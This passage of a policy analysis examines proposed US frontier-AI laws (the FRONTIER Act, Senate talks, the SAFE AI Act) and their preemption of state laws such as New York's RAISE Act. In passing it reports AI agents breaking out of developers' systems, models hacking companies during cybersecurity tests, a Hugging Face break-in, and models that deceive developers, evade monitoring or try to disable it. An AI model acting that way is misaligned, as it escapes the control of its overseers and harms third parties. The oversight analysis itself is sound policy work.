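The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, is more favorable. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of supportive statements published by Lori Trahan's office, AVERI describes the bill as the strongest federal proposal to date. It also wants clearer auditing provisions, and wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The overlap between the two outside checks needs clarifying. Alder would need both a compliance audit and an IVO, but the IVO would also have to determine whether Alder was following its framework. The bill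 doesn't settle whether one organization could do both jobs or which finding would prevail if they disagreed.

### What financial auditing can teach

Supporters often compare IVOs to financial auditors. A public company prepares its accounts under common rules, then pays an outside firm to check them. This arrangement failed at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. In response, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, barred the firms from selling many other services to companies they audit, and required them to rotate the partners in charge.

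Carbon markets offer a more recent warning. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes projects that earned credits for reducing methane from livestock manure. The developers chose and paid their auditors, who approved credits based on inflated estimates of what emissions would have been without the projects. An IVO would also have to judge a prediction while depending on a client that wants a favorable answer.

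The FRONTIER Act applies some of the lessons from Enron. The under secretary could revoke licenses, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. ARI would go further by passing developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, capping the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer, and requiring verifiers to rotate.

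The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk, which is a stronger incentive to judge it accurately than protecting a reputation. But Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers can't yet price catastrophic AI risk because they lack trusted outside assessments. Insurers may therefore need verifiers' assessments before insurance can replace verification. The two could also work together, with insurers choosing the verifiers.

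Financial auditing is a fairly good comparison for the compliance audit, in which an outsider checks a company's conduct against a written document, but a much weaker one for IVOs. Financial auditors can confirm a cash balance with the bank, and they apply detailed accounting standards that took decades to develop. No comparable standards exist for catastrophic risk. Bankruptcies and corrected accounts also expose bad financial audits fairly often. But an IVO could underestimate a small chance of disaster for years without anyone noticing, because a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year will most likely cause none in its first ten years.

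The market for IVOs would also be much smaller than the market for financial auditors. Thousands of public companies need auditors, so a large audit firm can survive losing a client. If five developers qualified as very large and three IVOs served them, an IVO would have fewer than two clients on average, and losing one could put it out of business. A cap on revenue from a single client would be hard to apply in a market this small. Paying IVOs from a common fund and having the government assign them would do more to protect their independence.

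Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill would make developers and IVOs keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it contains no general rule on what a developer must record while training or testing a model. An IVO might therefore have to reconstruct a failure from whatever records the company happened to keep.

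Investors who lose money because of a careless financial audit can sometimes sue the auditor. An IVO, by contrast, would be immune from almost every claim over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, a standard the bill borrows from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO acted for a wrongful purpose, knowing it had no justification, and in disregard of an obvious danger. An IVO that followed the bill's rules and the under secretary's guidance would not be liable as a matter of law.

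Suppose an IVO carelessly skips half the tests in its plan, and the model then shuts down a hospital network, killing 60 people and doing $3 billion in damage. The hospitals could recover nothing from the IVO because the exception doesn't cover property. The families would probably lose as well, since carelessness isn't willful misconduct. The under secretary could revoke the IVO's license, but section 5 sets no fine for an IVO, even one that knowingly lies in a report. Other federal laws against lying to the government would still apply.

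Some protection from liability is reasonable because a single large judgment would bankrupt a small evaluator, and few competent organizations would take the work if they could be liable for a trillion-dollar disaster. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners are checking the same risks, but opposes it once the public depends on the private verifier's work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would depend on that work from the first assessment. Congress could instead make a negligent IVO liable up to a fixed multiple of its fees, which it could insure against but would still not want to lose.

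## The proposals of autumn 2026: a Senate draft, a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, as the public was learning that AI agents could break out of their developers' systems. Pressure on Congress grew in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later, leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and AI-related stocks fell around the world.

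Three proposals from autumn 2026 go beyond the July bill, and they are at very different stages. Senate negotiators have published no text, so outsiders know their plan only from aides, lobbyists and the senators' statements. Trahan released revised provisions for the FRONTIER Act on November 19, but the bill formally before the House still has its July wording. Also on November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They followed it with a discussion draft on December 2, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

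### The Senate talks

The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The next day, Rozen (2026) described its main terms in a Reuters story, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The bill would cover only the most advanced models and impose a duty of care on their developers, who would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

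A second story, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that the commerce secretary could check compliance by asking a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps and by sending government auditors to test its products (Rozen, 2026).

A company must do more under a duty of care than under a duty to follow its own framework. Suppose Alder, a fictional developer of a popular chatbot, finds that its new model can help a novice design a virus. Under a framework law, the main issue would be whether Alder did what its framework promised. Under a duty of care, officials could ask whether a careful company would have done more, such as removing virology papers from the training data or offering the biology features only to vetted laboratories. If so, Alder would have broken the law even if its framework mentioned neither precaution.

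Deciding what counts as reasonable is difficult, and Reuters could not establish what would qualify. Courts often start with common practice in the industry, but they don't have to accept it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios at the time. By the same reasoning, an AI company couldn't defend a weak safeguard by showing that its competitors were equally lax. But while the judges in that case could examine an actual wreck and storm, the commerce secretary would have to judge precautions against a disaster that had not happened, with no earlier cases to draw on.

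The negotiators have not said publicly what would happen to a company that failed to satisfy the secretary, or whether injured people could sue. Without a penalty, the duty would mostly give officials a right to ask questions.

The government could also block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still debating how much power officials would have. An important question is whether the government must persuade a judge before it blocks a model or may act first and leave the company to sue. If officials may act first, the company bears the cost of any delay. Commerce's controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days in June, and an ordinary lawsuit would barely have started by then. If officials must go to court first, the public could be exposed to an unsafe model while the judge reviews the evidence. ARI has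 proposed a short hold that expires unless a court extends it, which would limit both problems.

A power over releases would also come too late for failures during testing, like the Hugging Face break-in. The Senate bill would need to cover internal use too, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) identified who runs the tests as the central dispute. Klobuchar wants developers to work with "government experts" to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department, which Cruz's committee oversees, has its own testers at CAISI.

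Each side has a good argument. The national laboratories have classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, which CAISI's testers would need to tell whether a model's answer was dangerous or only sounded dangerous. But CAISI already tests language models and works with the companies that make them. The senators could divide the work, with CAISI running the general tests and the laboratories running the weapons tests.

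The division would be harder for loss of control, which is nobody's traditional specialty. Cruz has described the bill as a response to "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats," and Cantwell's list adds only cyberattacks. A bill limited to those subjects would not cover tests of whether a model deceives its developer or evades monitoring, even though the incidents that made the talks urgent involved AI agents acting against instructions.

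The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on "certain risks" from AI models. One aide gave the example of a person using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies objected early to that part of the plan. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. The Senate plan, as Reuters described it, would not meet the third request and might not meet the first. A duty of care is binding, but the company first decides what is reasonable, and officials can only challenge that decision afterward.

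No Senate text appears to have come out by early December. Before the August recess, Cruz had canceled a markup (the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it), saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He suggested in September that the committee might hold one, but it does not appear to have done so. Little time was left before the November elections, since the House planned only one more week in session. On September 14, Trump said that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules.

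In early October, Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, which suggests she was not satisfied with the negotiators' draft. By late November, disputes between committees were slowing the bipartisan effort. Nobody appears to have declared the talks over, but the negotiators have not published a bill.

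A newer Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, does have text. Introduced by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet*, by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), describes it as a licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Under licensing, a company has to wait for officials to reach a decision, whereas it may release its model without one if the government has only a power to block. Waiting is safer if the regulator is understaffed, but it would also give companies a strong reason to complain about every delay.

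### Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act

Under the July bill, Alder could refuse a correction recommended by its independent verification organization (IVO) without paying a fine. Trahan's revision would let officials order the correction. This is probably her most important change, because it lets officials act on a known weakness before it becomes an emergency.

The basis for this power would still be uncertain. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three proposals with text, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. An official would therefore have to justify each order from the verifier's findings about a single company. Alder could reply that it had broken no written rule, and a competitor with the same weakness might receive a milder order or none. Publishing the reasons for each order would help companies see what officials expected and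 let courts compare cases.

The revision would also guarantee access for evaluators and let the government assign them to companies. The July text already gave IVOs a right of access, so the power to assign them is the bigger change. If the government chose the evaluator, Alder could not replace it after a bad report.

Assignment is optional in Trahan's plan, however, and officials who choose a company's verifier could pick a lenient one for a company they favor. They could reduce that risk by drawing lots among the qualified verifiers or rotating them on a fixed schedule.

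Congress may have some evidence on the supply of auditors before it acts. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If several companies have to share one small firm, or hire accountants with no experience of testing models, the sponsors will know that private verification needs more time or more government testers.

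Trahan also proposes an Office of AI Security whose head, unlike the July bill's under secretary, would need Senate confirmation. A public hearing would let senators ask a nominee about ties to the AI industry and plans for licensing verifiers. Confirmation would also give the head more standing in a dispute with the White House or a large developer. But it can take months, and the July bill gave the regulator only 180 days to issue its main rules. If that deadline stays, an acting official may have to write them. Confirmation also would not provide the money the office lacks.

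**More incidents to report.** Trahan would make near misses reportable, along with incidents that a company should have known about.

Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights in March. Alder's security logs record the theft, but the company has cut the team that reads them and discovers the theft only in June. Under the July text, Alder could argue that the 72-hour deadline started in June, when it first had reason to believe something was wrong. A company that paid less attention to its systems would then have fewer incidents to report. The revision would prevent this by holding Alder responsible for what a reasonably attentive company would have noticed in March.

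The near-miss rule should cover cases that the July definition left out, such as the user who obtained nerve agent instructions from a model but was arrested before making the agent.

Trahan will need a narrower definition of a near miss than the June draft's, which counted every failure of a safeguard. She could limit the term to events that would have become critical safety incidents if one more safeguard had failed or one more person had acted. The nerve agent case meets that test, but a user tricking a model into telling rude jokes doesn't.

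Officials would also have to decide how to treat companies that report. In US aviation, pilots who report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system can receive some protection from penalties, because regulators learn more when people aren't afraid to come forward. A developer that expects a fine for every near miss will be tempted to define "near miss" narrowly. Limited protection for prompt and honest reports would make sense, as long as it excluded companies that let the same failure happen again.

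**Who supports the revision.** Obernolte, the July bill's lead sponsor, has not signed on. Trahan has said that she is still talking to him, according to Hashim and colleagues. They describe the SAFE AI Act as the only new frontier bill with formal support from both parties, so the July bill's other Republican sponsors, Franklin and Houchin, have not signed on to Trahan's version either. It is less clear whether the two remaining Democrats, Peters and Subramanyam, support it. In August, Subramanyam wanted stronger language on containing models, and the near-miss rule partly addresses that.

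State law is the most likely obstacle to an agreement. Trahan's revision would leave stricter state standards in place. The sponsors of the July bill had presented its uniform standards in their summary as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Peters also welcomed the July bill for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork," in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Trahan has therefore removed a feature that helped bring her cosponsors together. She could probably win Obernolte back by restoring some preemption, but the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September would object.

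### The SAFE AI Act

The November outline called for fairly familiar measures: safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It also promised companies due process and would let states adopt stronger protections. Maloy emphasized that companies should show they have done the necessary work before a system goes into wide use.

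The discussion draft released two weeks later goes much further than the July FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even if only to their own staff. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

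The arrangement resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing resident inspectors at operating power plants, where they can watch daily work instead of relying on documents the owner submits. An evaluator inside Alder could likewise notice that engineers had switched off a monitoring tool to meet a deadline, which a verifier reading documents months later might never learn.

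Inspectors need to be able to get problems fixed as well as be present. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure concluded that supervisors had found serious weaknesses in the bank's risk management but had not forced it to correct them quickly enough. The SAFE AI Act deals with this better than the July FRONTIER Act because its evaluators would test models against binding standards, and a failed test could keep a model off the market.

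Those standards could also set the same limit for everyone, whereas the July bill would let a more lucrative model be more dangerous. Good standards will be hard to write, and the first would probably have to rely on what testers can already measure, such as how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work or how often it tries to disable monitoring.

Staffing would be a serious problem. Six evaluators at each of ten companies, at $250,000 per evaluator, would cost $15 million a year, more than CAISI's entire budget for fiscal 2026. The government would also have to compete for evaluators with the companies they examine, and a company could hire one away after a year. Limits on moving directly to an examined company would help, but they would also make recruitment harder.

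Testing models before internal use is an advance over a power that covers only public releases, but the tests themselves can be dangerous. Anthropic's models hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, so an evaluator who tests a dangerous model in a poorly isolated system could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. The standards should therefore cover the test environment as well as the model, whoever runs the test.

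**Limits on the pace of development.** According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft is the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It would let CAISI require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into development. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

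A limit on resources would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. Suppose Alder trained its last model with 10^27 operations and CAISI allowed it to use at most three times as many for the next. Inspectors could check compliance from computing records. But if better algorithms made each operation twice as useful, the new model would be equivalent to one trained with six times as much computation under the old methods, so the rule would slow Alder down less than it appeared to. A limit on capabilities would address the danger itself, but it would need tests that remain informative as models improve, and Alder might not know that it had crossed the limit until training was over.

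An oversight rule might be more practical. For example, CAISI could require a qualified person to approve each large training run and to review any change that an AI system proposed to its own monitoring. The rule would have to ensure that the person had time to understand each decision, which an engineer approving 400 changes a day would not.

This would be an extraordinary power for a small office, and companies would challenge it in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. A statute that expressly allowed limits on the growth of AI capabilities would be much easier to defend than an agency's novel reading of an older law.

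The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face is the obvious example of such a third party. Under ordinary negligence law, the injured company has to show that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. If liability depends only on whether the model did something unintended, the company would have a much simpler case. The developer, which is best able to prevent such actions, would also have a direct financial reason to do so.

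The word "unintended" could cause disputes, though. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers on a criminal's instructions, the criminal intended the attack but the developer did not. A final bill should specify whose intention counts.

The commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until January 1, 2029. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

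Some delay is unavoidable, because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can apply them. Incident reporting needs neither, so the sponsors could make that duty take effect earlier without changing the rest of the timetable. California has collected incident reports since January 2026, and a federal office could start within weeks by adopting a short form and a secure address for receiving them.

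Maloy gives the SAFE AI Act Republican support, which Trahan's revision currently lacks, but one Republican is a small start. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were consulting experts and the committees with jurisdiction, so the text may change before they formally introduce it.

### The proposals compared with the July bill

| | July FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | Trahan's revision | SAFE AI Act |
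|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced as H.R. 9925 | No published text | Revised provisions released November 19 | Discussion draft released December 2 |
| Coverage | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Frontier developers, with near misses and incidents they should have known about now reportable | Frontier models, including those used only inside the company |
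| Checking | Yearly compliance audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones | Proof of reasonable steps on request; government auditors; senators disagree on who runs the tests | Verifiers with guaranteed access, whom the government may assign | Government evaluators inside companies, testing against government standards |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Government may block a release, subject to challenge in federal court | Government may block dangerous models | Commerce secretary may block a release; emergency orders available almost immediately |
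| Enforcement | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order; no power to order a verifier's corrections | Duty of care; no announced penalties | Officials may order corrections | Civil penalties; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

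## What the federal bills would do to the RAISE Act and other state laws

New York will start enforcing the RAISE Act on January 1, 2027, two days before the current Congress ends, so the act will almost certainly be in force before any federal frontier law takes effect. The June discussion draft would have suspended much of the RAISE Act for three years. The July FRONTIER Act would probably displace most of it permanently, while Trahan's November revision and the SAFE AI Act would leave it in place and add a federal minimum. The Senate negotiators also want to stop states from enforcing laws on "certain risks," but they have published no text showing which duties they mean.

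### The RAISE Act, duty by duty

In this table, a duty "falls" if New York could no longer enforce it.

| RAISE Act duty | No federal law | June draft | July FRONTIER Act | Trahan's revision | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a detailed framework and follow it | Stands | Falls for three years | Falls | Stands | Stands |
| Transparency report on each new model | Stands | Risk assessments fall for three years; the rest is unclear | Risk assessments fall; basic facts may stand | Stands | Stands |
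| Incident reports within 72 hours | Stands | Unclear for released models; probably falls for three years for others | Falls | Stands; the federal rule adds near misses | Stands |
| Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Stands | Probably falls for three years | Falls | Stands | Stands |
| Disclosure statement naming owners | Stands | Unclear | Probably falls | Stands | Stands |
| Ban on misleading safety claims | Stands | Probably stands | Unclear | Stands | Stands |
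| State office's power to add reporting rules | Stands | Mostly falls for three years | Falls | Stands | Stands |

The July column follows the sponsors' view that their bill would displace existing state laws. The bill's wording can also be read as leaving those laws in force.

Under the two proposals with a federal floor, a developer would have to follow both federal and state rules, and could usually do so by following the stricter one. The final text should make clear that a state rule survives even if it only equals the federal rule. A clause that saved only "stricter" laws would lead to disputes over whether New York's 72-hour deadline survives, because the July bill sets the same deadline. Some duplicate paperwork would remain, but New York could remove part of it without Congress, because the RAISE Act lets the state office treat a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its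 own.

### The June draft and Bullock's objection

The June draft targeted state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including setting its training objectives, training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempted general laws and "post-deployment activities."

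Most of a RAISE Act framework concerns tests and decisions before release, so the framework requirement would have been preempted. It is less clear whether the incident reporting rule would have been. If thieves took the weights of a model already on sale, New York could have argued that the rule concerned events after deployment. If they took an unreleased model, which might well be more dangerous, the state probably couldn't have demanded a report.

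*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have had no firm precedent. It is much narrower than "relating to," which would cover any state law with a connection to AI. But it is broader than the wording of the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email, which displaces a state law only if it "expressly regulates" the subject. Bullock therefore expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice. The main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law did not let states do.

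By that test, Bullock thought, the draft might have displaced chatbot laws that a company could obey only by retraining its model, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. Several other laws would almost certainly have fallen:

- Texas's TRAIGA, which among other things forbids developing an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material;
- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data;
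- Colorado's replacement for its algorithmic discrimination law;
- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

Bullock nevertheless considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, mainly because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules and enforce them nationally. Under SB 53, xAI has published a framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois's audit law gives no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors, whom the developers choose and pay, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by going easy on their clients.

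Even so, Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good if Congress enacted it unchanged. The larger loss would have been laws that states had not yet written. California, New York and Illinois passed modest frontier laws as a foundation, and stronger ones might become politically possible from 2027 to 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. States have also found it far easier than Congress to pass such laws. A federal framework that was adequate in 2026 might therefore have become inadequate but stayed in place, with the states unable to add to it. Bullock also thought it was a political mistake to give up child safety laws, which have powerful supporters, for a bill that offered nothing on child safety.

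The prediction about the courts is less certain than the rest of the argument. By the article's own account, the statutes in Bullock's precedents had broader preemption clauses than the June draft, so a judge might have spared more state laws than Bullock feared. The preemption would also have expired after three years, and the RAISE Act would then have resumed automatically. But three years is a long time in AI development, and a state legislature is less likely to write a new law when it can't tell whether the law would survive.

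Bullock would have accepted what the article calls one-to-one preemption, in which strong federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk replace state laws that impose the same duties. The July bill comes close to that.

### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers

The sponsors dropped the word "development" and listed the subjects on which states could not act. In *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, Whitford (2026) describes the change as a response to early critics. A press release carried by Capitol Releases says the sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of comment and welcomes the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group.

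Under section 9 of the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, no state or city could "adopt or enforce" a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. The first is disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, what its tests for that risk found, and other facts about a model that bear on the risk. The second is outside auditing and verification of how a developer handles catastrophic risk. The third is the reporting of safety and security incidents to any government body.

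A state rule requiring Alder, a fictional company that makes a popular chatbot, to publish a framework clearly falls under the first subject. New York might argue that it could still require Alder to follow a framework, but it could hardly enforce that duty without seeing the framework, and a demand to see it would be a disclosure rule. New York could no longer require the transparency report to include catastrophic risk assessments, which are the valuable part, but it might still be able to require the release date, the languages and the contact address.

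The ownership filing is a harder case. The second subject includes any registration a developer must obtain in connection with developing a model, if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. New York's disclosure statement looks like a registration, because a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without one. The state could argue that a list of shareholders does nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. It could also defend its ban on misleading safety claims on the ground that the ban doesn't require any disclosure. If that defense failed, New York's general law against deceptive business practices would still apply.

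The list omits rules on what developers may do. Requiring every developer to be able to shut down its models, as the California bill Newsom vetoed would have done, is not a matter of disclosure, auditing or reporting, and neither is imposing a duty of care or letting a state halt a dangerous model. Read literally, section 9 would let New York require a shutdown switch but bar it from sending an auditor to check that the switch works.

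Companies would still challenge such laws. They could argue that a state order halting a model conflicts with the commerce secretary's emergency powers. Courts can find a conflict even where a statute has a clause protecting state law, as the Supreme Court did in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a case about airbags. But the sponsors' explanation would help the states. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, section 9 matches preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies," and the act contains no general safety standard or duty of care.

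Section 9 also has four exceptions:

- **General laws.** States could enforce laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers." This would protect negligence claims, data breach laws and probably California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI.
- **Deployers and users.** A state could regulate how a hospital or bank uses AI, as long as it put no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release.
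- **Minors.** States could protect children from harm caused by the use of AI, including through age checks and parental controls.
- **State purchasing.** A state could set conditions on the AI systems that its own government buys or uses.

The last exception might leave states more power than it appears to. New York could choose to buy only from developers that promise to report incidents to the state within 72 hours. But the exception mentions only state governments, so New York City would have a weaker claim to impose the same condition.

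### Whether "new" spares the existing laws

The RAISE Act became law in December 2025. If "new" in section 9 means later than the federal act, the section would not displace the RAISE Act's duties. Courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, and "new" would have none if the section displaced old and new laws alike.

But the sponsors plainly want the clause to reach existing laws. Trahan's summary describes it as "aimed at" closely related state statutes and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which had passed before the sponsors introduced the bill. The ban covers enforcing a law as well as adopting one. If the three laws survived, companies would face both federal and state rules, and the bill would only keep the patchwork its sponsors complain about from growing.

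None of this is conclusive. The word "enforce" would serve a purpose even if the ban covered only later laws, since a state might pass one despite the ban and then try to enforce it. A summary from one member's office also carries little weight in court, because Congress doesn't vote on it.

Third, "new" could mean additional to what federal law already requires, in which case New York could keep any duty that matched the federal one. The federal law on medical devices bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" its own, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Supreme Court allowed claims based on state duties that matched the federal duties. The word "substantive" would also help New York, since a rule that Alder send the state a copy of its federal incident report would require no new information.

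The wording favors the states, and judges now tend to give it more weight than the purpose, which favors the companies. Either side could still lose, and developers would have to decide whether to keep complying with the RAISE Act until the courts ruled.

Even the reading most favorable to New York would stop the state from adding to its law. The state office could not use its power to add reporting requirements, because those would be new under any definition. In Illinois, the legislature enacted a yearly audit requirement in 2026, but no developer has to hire an auditor until January 1, 2028. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, a developer could argue that the audit requirement was new because no developer had yet had to comply with it.

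The sponsors could settle all this with one sentence on whether the clause applies to laws that states enacted before it.

### A shield that starts before the duties

Section 9 has no start date of its own, and a federal statute ordinarily takes effect on the day it becomes law. Most of the federal duties that would replace the state ones start later. If the FRONTIER Act became law on July 1, 2027, the main dates would be:

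- **July 1, 2027:** states lose the power to enforce their laws on the three subjects. Developers owe a federal transparency report on any new model they release.
- **December 28, 2027:** the under secretary must have opened a channel for incident reports and issued minimum requirements for frameworks.
- **July 1, 2028:** large developers must have published frameworks, hired auditors and registered.
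- **End of 2029:** the first reports from licensed verifiers might arrive, if the under secretary licensed a verifier in July 2028.

On the sponsors' reading, Alder could therefore take its framework off its website in July 2027 and not have to provide another for a year. It might leave the framework up to avoid bad publicity, but no frontier law would require it to. Without a framework, its federal transparency reports could contain little detail.

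The gap in incident reporting is shorter but more dangerous. The bill requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours through the under secretary's channel, which might not exist for the first 180 days. During that time, a company could reasonably claim that it had no way to comply. Only the rule for imminent danger to life works without the channel, because it requires a report to a law enforcement agency.

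A bill can avoid a gap between state and federal duties by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement begins. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, has asked for something similar. A federal floor also leaves no gap. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would postpone most of its duties for 18 months, but the state laws would continue to apply in the meantime.

Section 9 would also protect companies that have no duties under the bill. For the purposes of preemption, the bill's definition of an AI developer covers anyone who builds, trains or owns a model of any size and isn't solely a deployer. Representative Franklin told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, which is true of its duties but not of its preemption.

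Suppose a start-up uses 10^24 operations, one-hundredth of the frontier threshold, to train a model for designing viruses. The FRONTIER Act would not require the start-up to publish or report anything or to admit an auditor. The Act would also stop New York from imposing such requirements, because they would concern catastrophic risk. A company that counts as large under New York's law but not under the FRONTIER Act would not need a framework under federal law, and New York could no longer require one.

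This gap could grow because the under secretary may raise the federal thresholds by regulation. Each increase would release more companies from federal duties without restoring the states' power to regulate them. Limiting the shield to developers that owe the matching federal duty would close the gap.

The July bill has no expiry date either. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, and states could have planned for that. Under the July bill, states could regain their power only by persuading both chambers and the president to change the law, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby against it. This gives Bullock more reason to worry about a permanent 2026 framework, although the July bill also leaves states much more room to write other kinds of law.

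### What state attorneys general would keep

In exchange for losing their own frontier laws, states would get a role in enforcing the federal one. An attorney general who opted in would receive developers' incident reports, their summaries of risks from internal use, the licensed verifiers' reports and any warning that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An attorney general could also ask the under secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad in a verifier's published report. Any state could opt in, so Ohio or Arizona would gain access that only a few states have now.

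State attorneys general who opted in could also sue developers for violations, but a federal suit over the same violations would pause theirs. Only the US attorney general could enforce the commerce secretary's emergency orders.

This role depends on the under secretary's cooperation. The bill lets attorneys general opt in "pursuant to" her regulations, but a separate section says only that she "may" write them. If she never did, states might be unable to opt in, which they must do before they can sue. An administration hostile to state AI enforcement could therefore block the states by not writing the regulations. The bill should let an attorney general opt in by sending a letter.

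Concerns about secrecy could delay the sharing of verifiers' reports with states. The bill exempts the reports from the federal freedom of information law but not from state public records laws. A journalist could therefore request a state's copy, and whether the state had to release it would depend on its own exemptions. New York exempts RAISE Act reports from public records requests, but most states have never needed to consider whether to exempt such reports. Congress could require states to protect the reports as a condition of receiving them.

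Under the FRONTIER Act, a state agency such as New York's new office would lose more than the attorney general would. The office is supposed to build expertise by reading incident reports and talking to developers. It would have little left to do, because the reports would go to Commerce, which would then pass them to the attorney general with no deadline.

### Whistleblowers, training data and chatbots

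State whistleblower rules would probably survive the July bill. The bill's three subjects concern what a developer discloses, who audits it and what it reports, while a ban on firing an employee for speaking up concerns employment. A company might have a stronger case against the Illinois law's requirement to give monthly updates to the person who made an internal report. If the report was about how the company handles catastrophic risk, those updates could count as disclosures about that subject to an "other person," which section 9 covers.

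The state whistleblower rules would matter more than before because the July bill doesn't protect whistleblowers. The June draft did, but Bullock thought this protection had little value because it covered only employees who reported a violation of federal law, and state laws already protect them. Bullock preferred Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also protect someone who warned the government of a substantial and specific danger even if no law was broken. The Illinois rules cover such warnings too. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section either, so employees there would have only the state's general protections.

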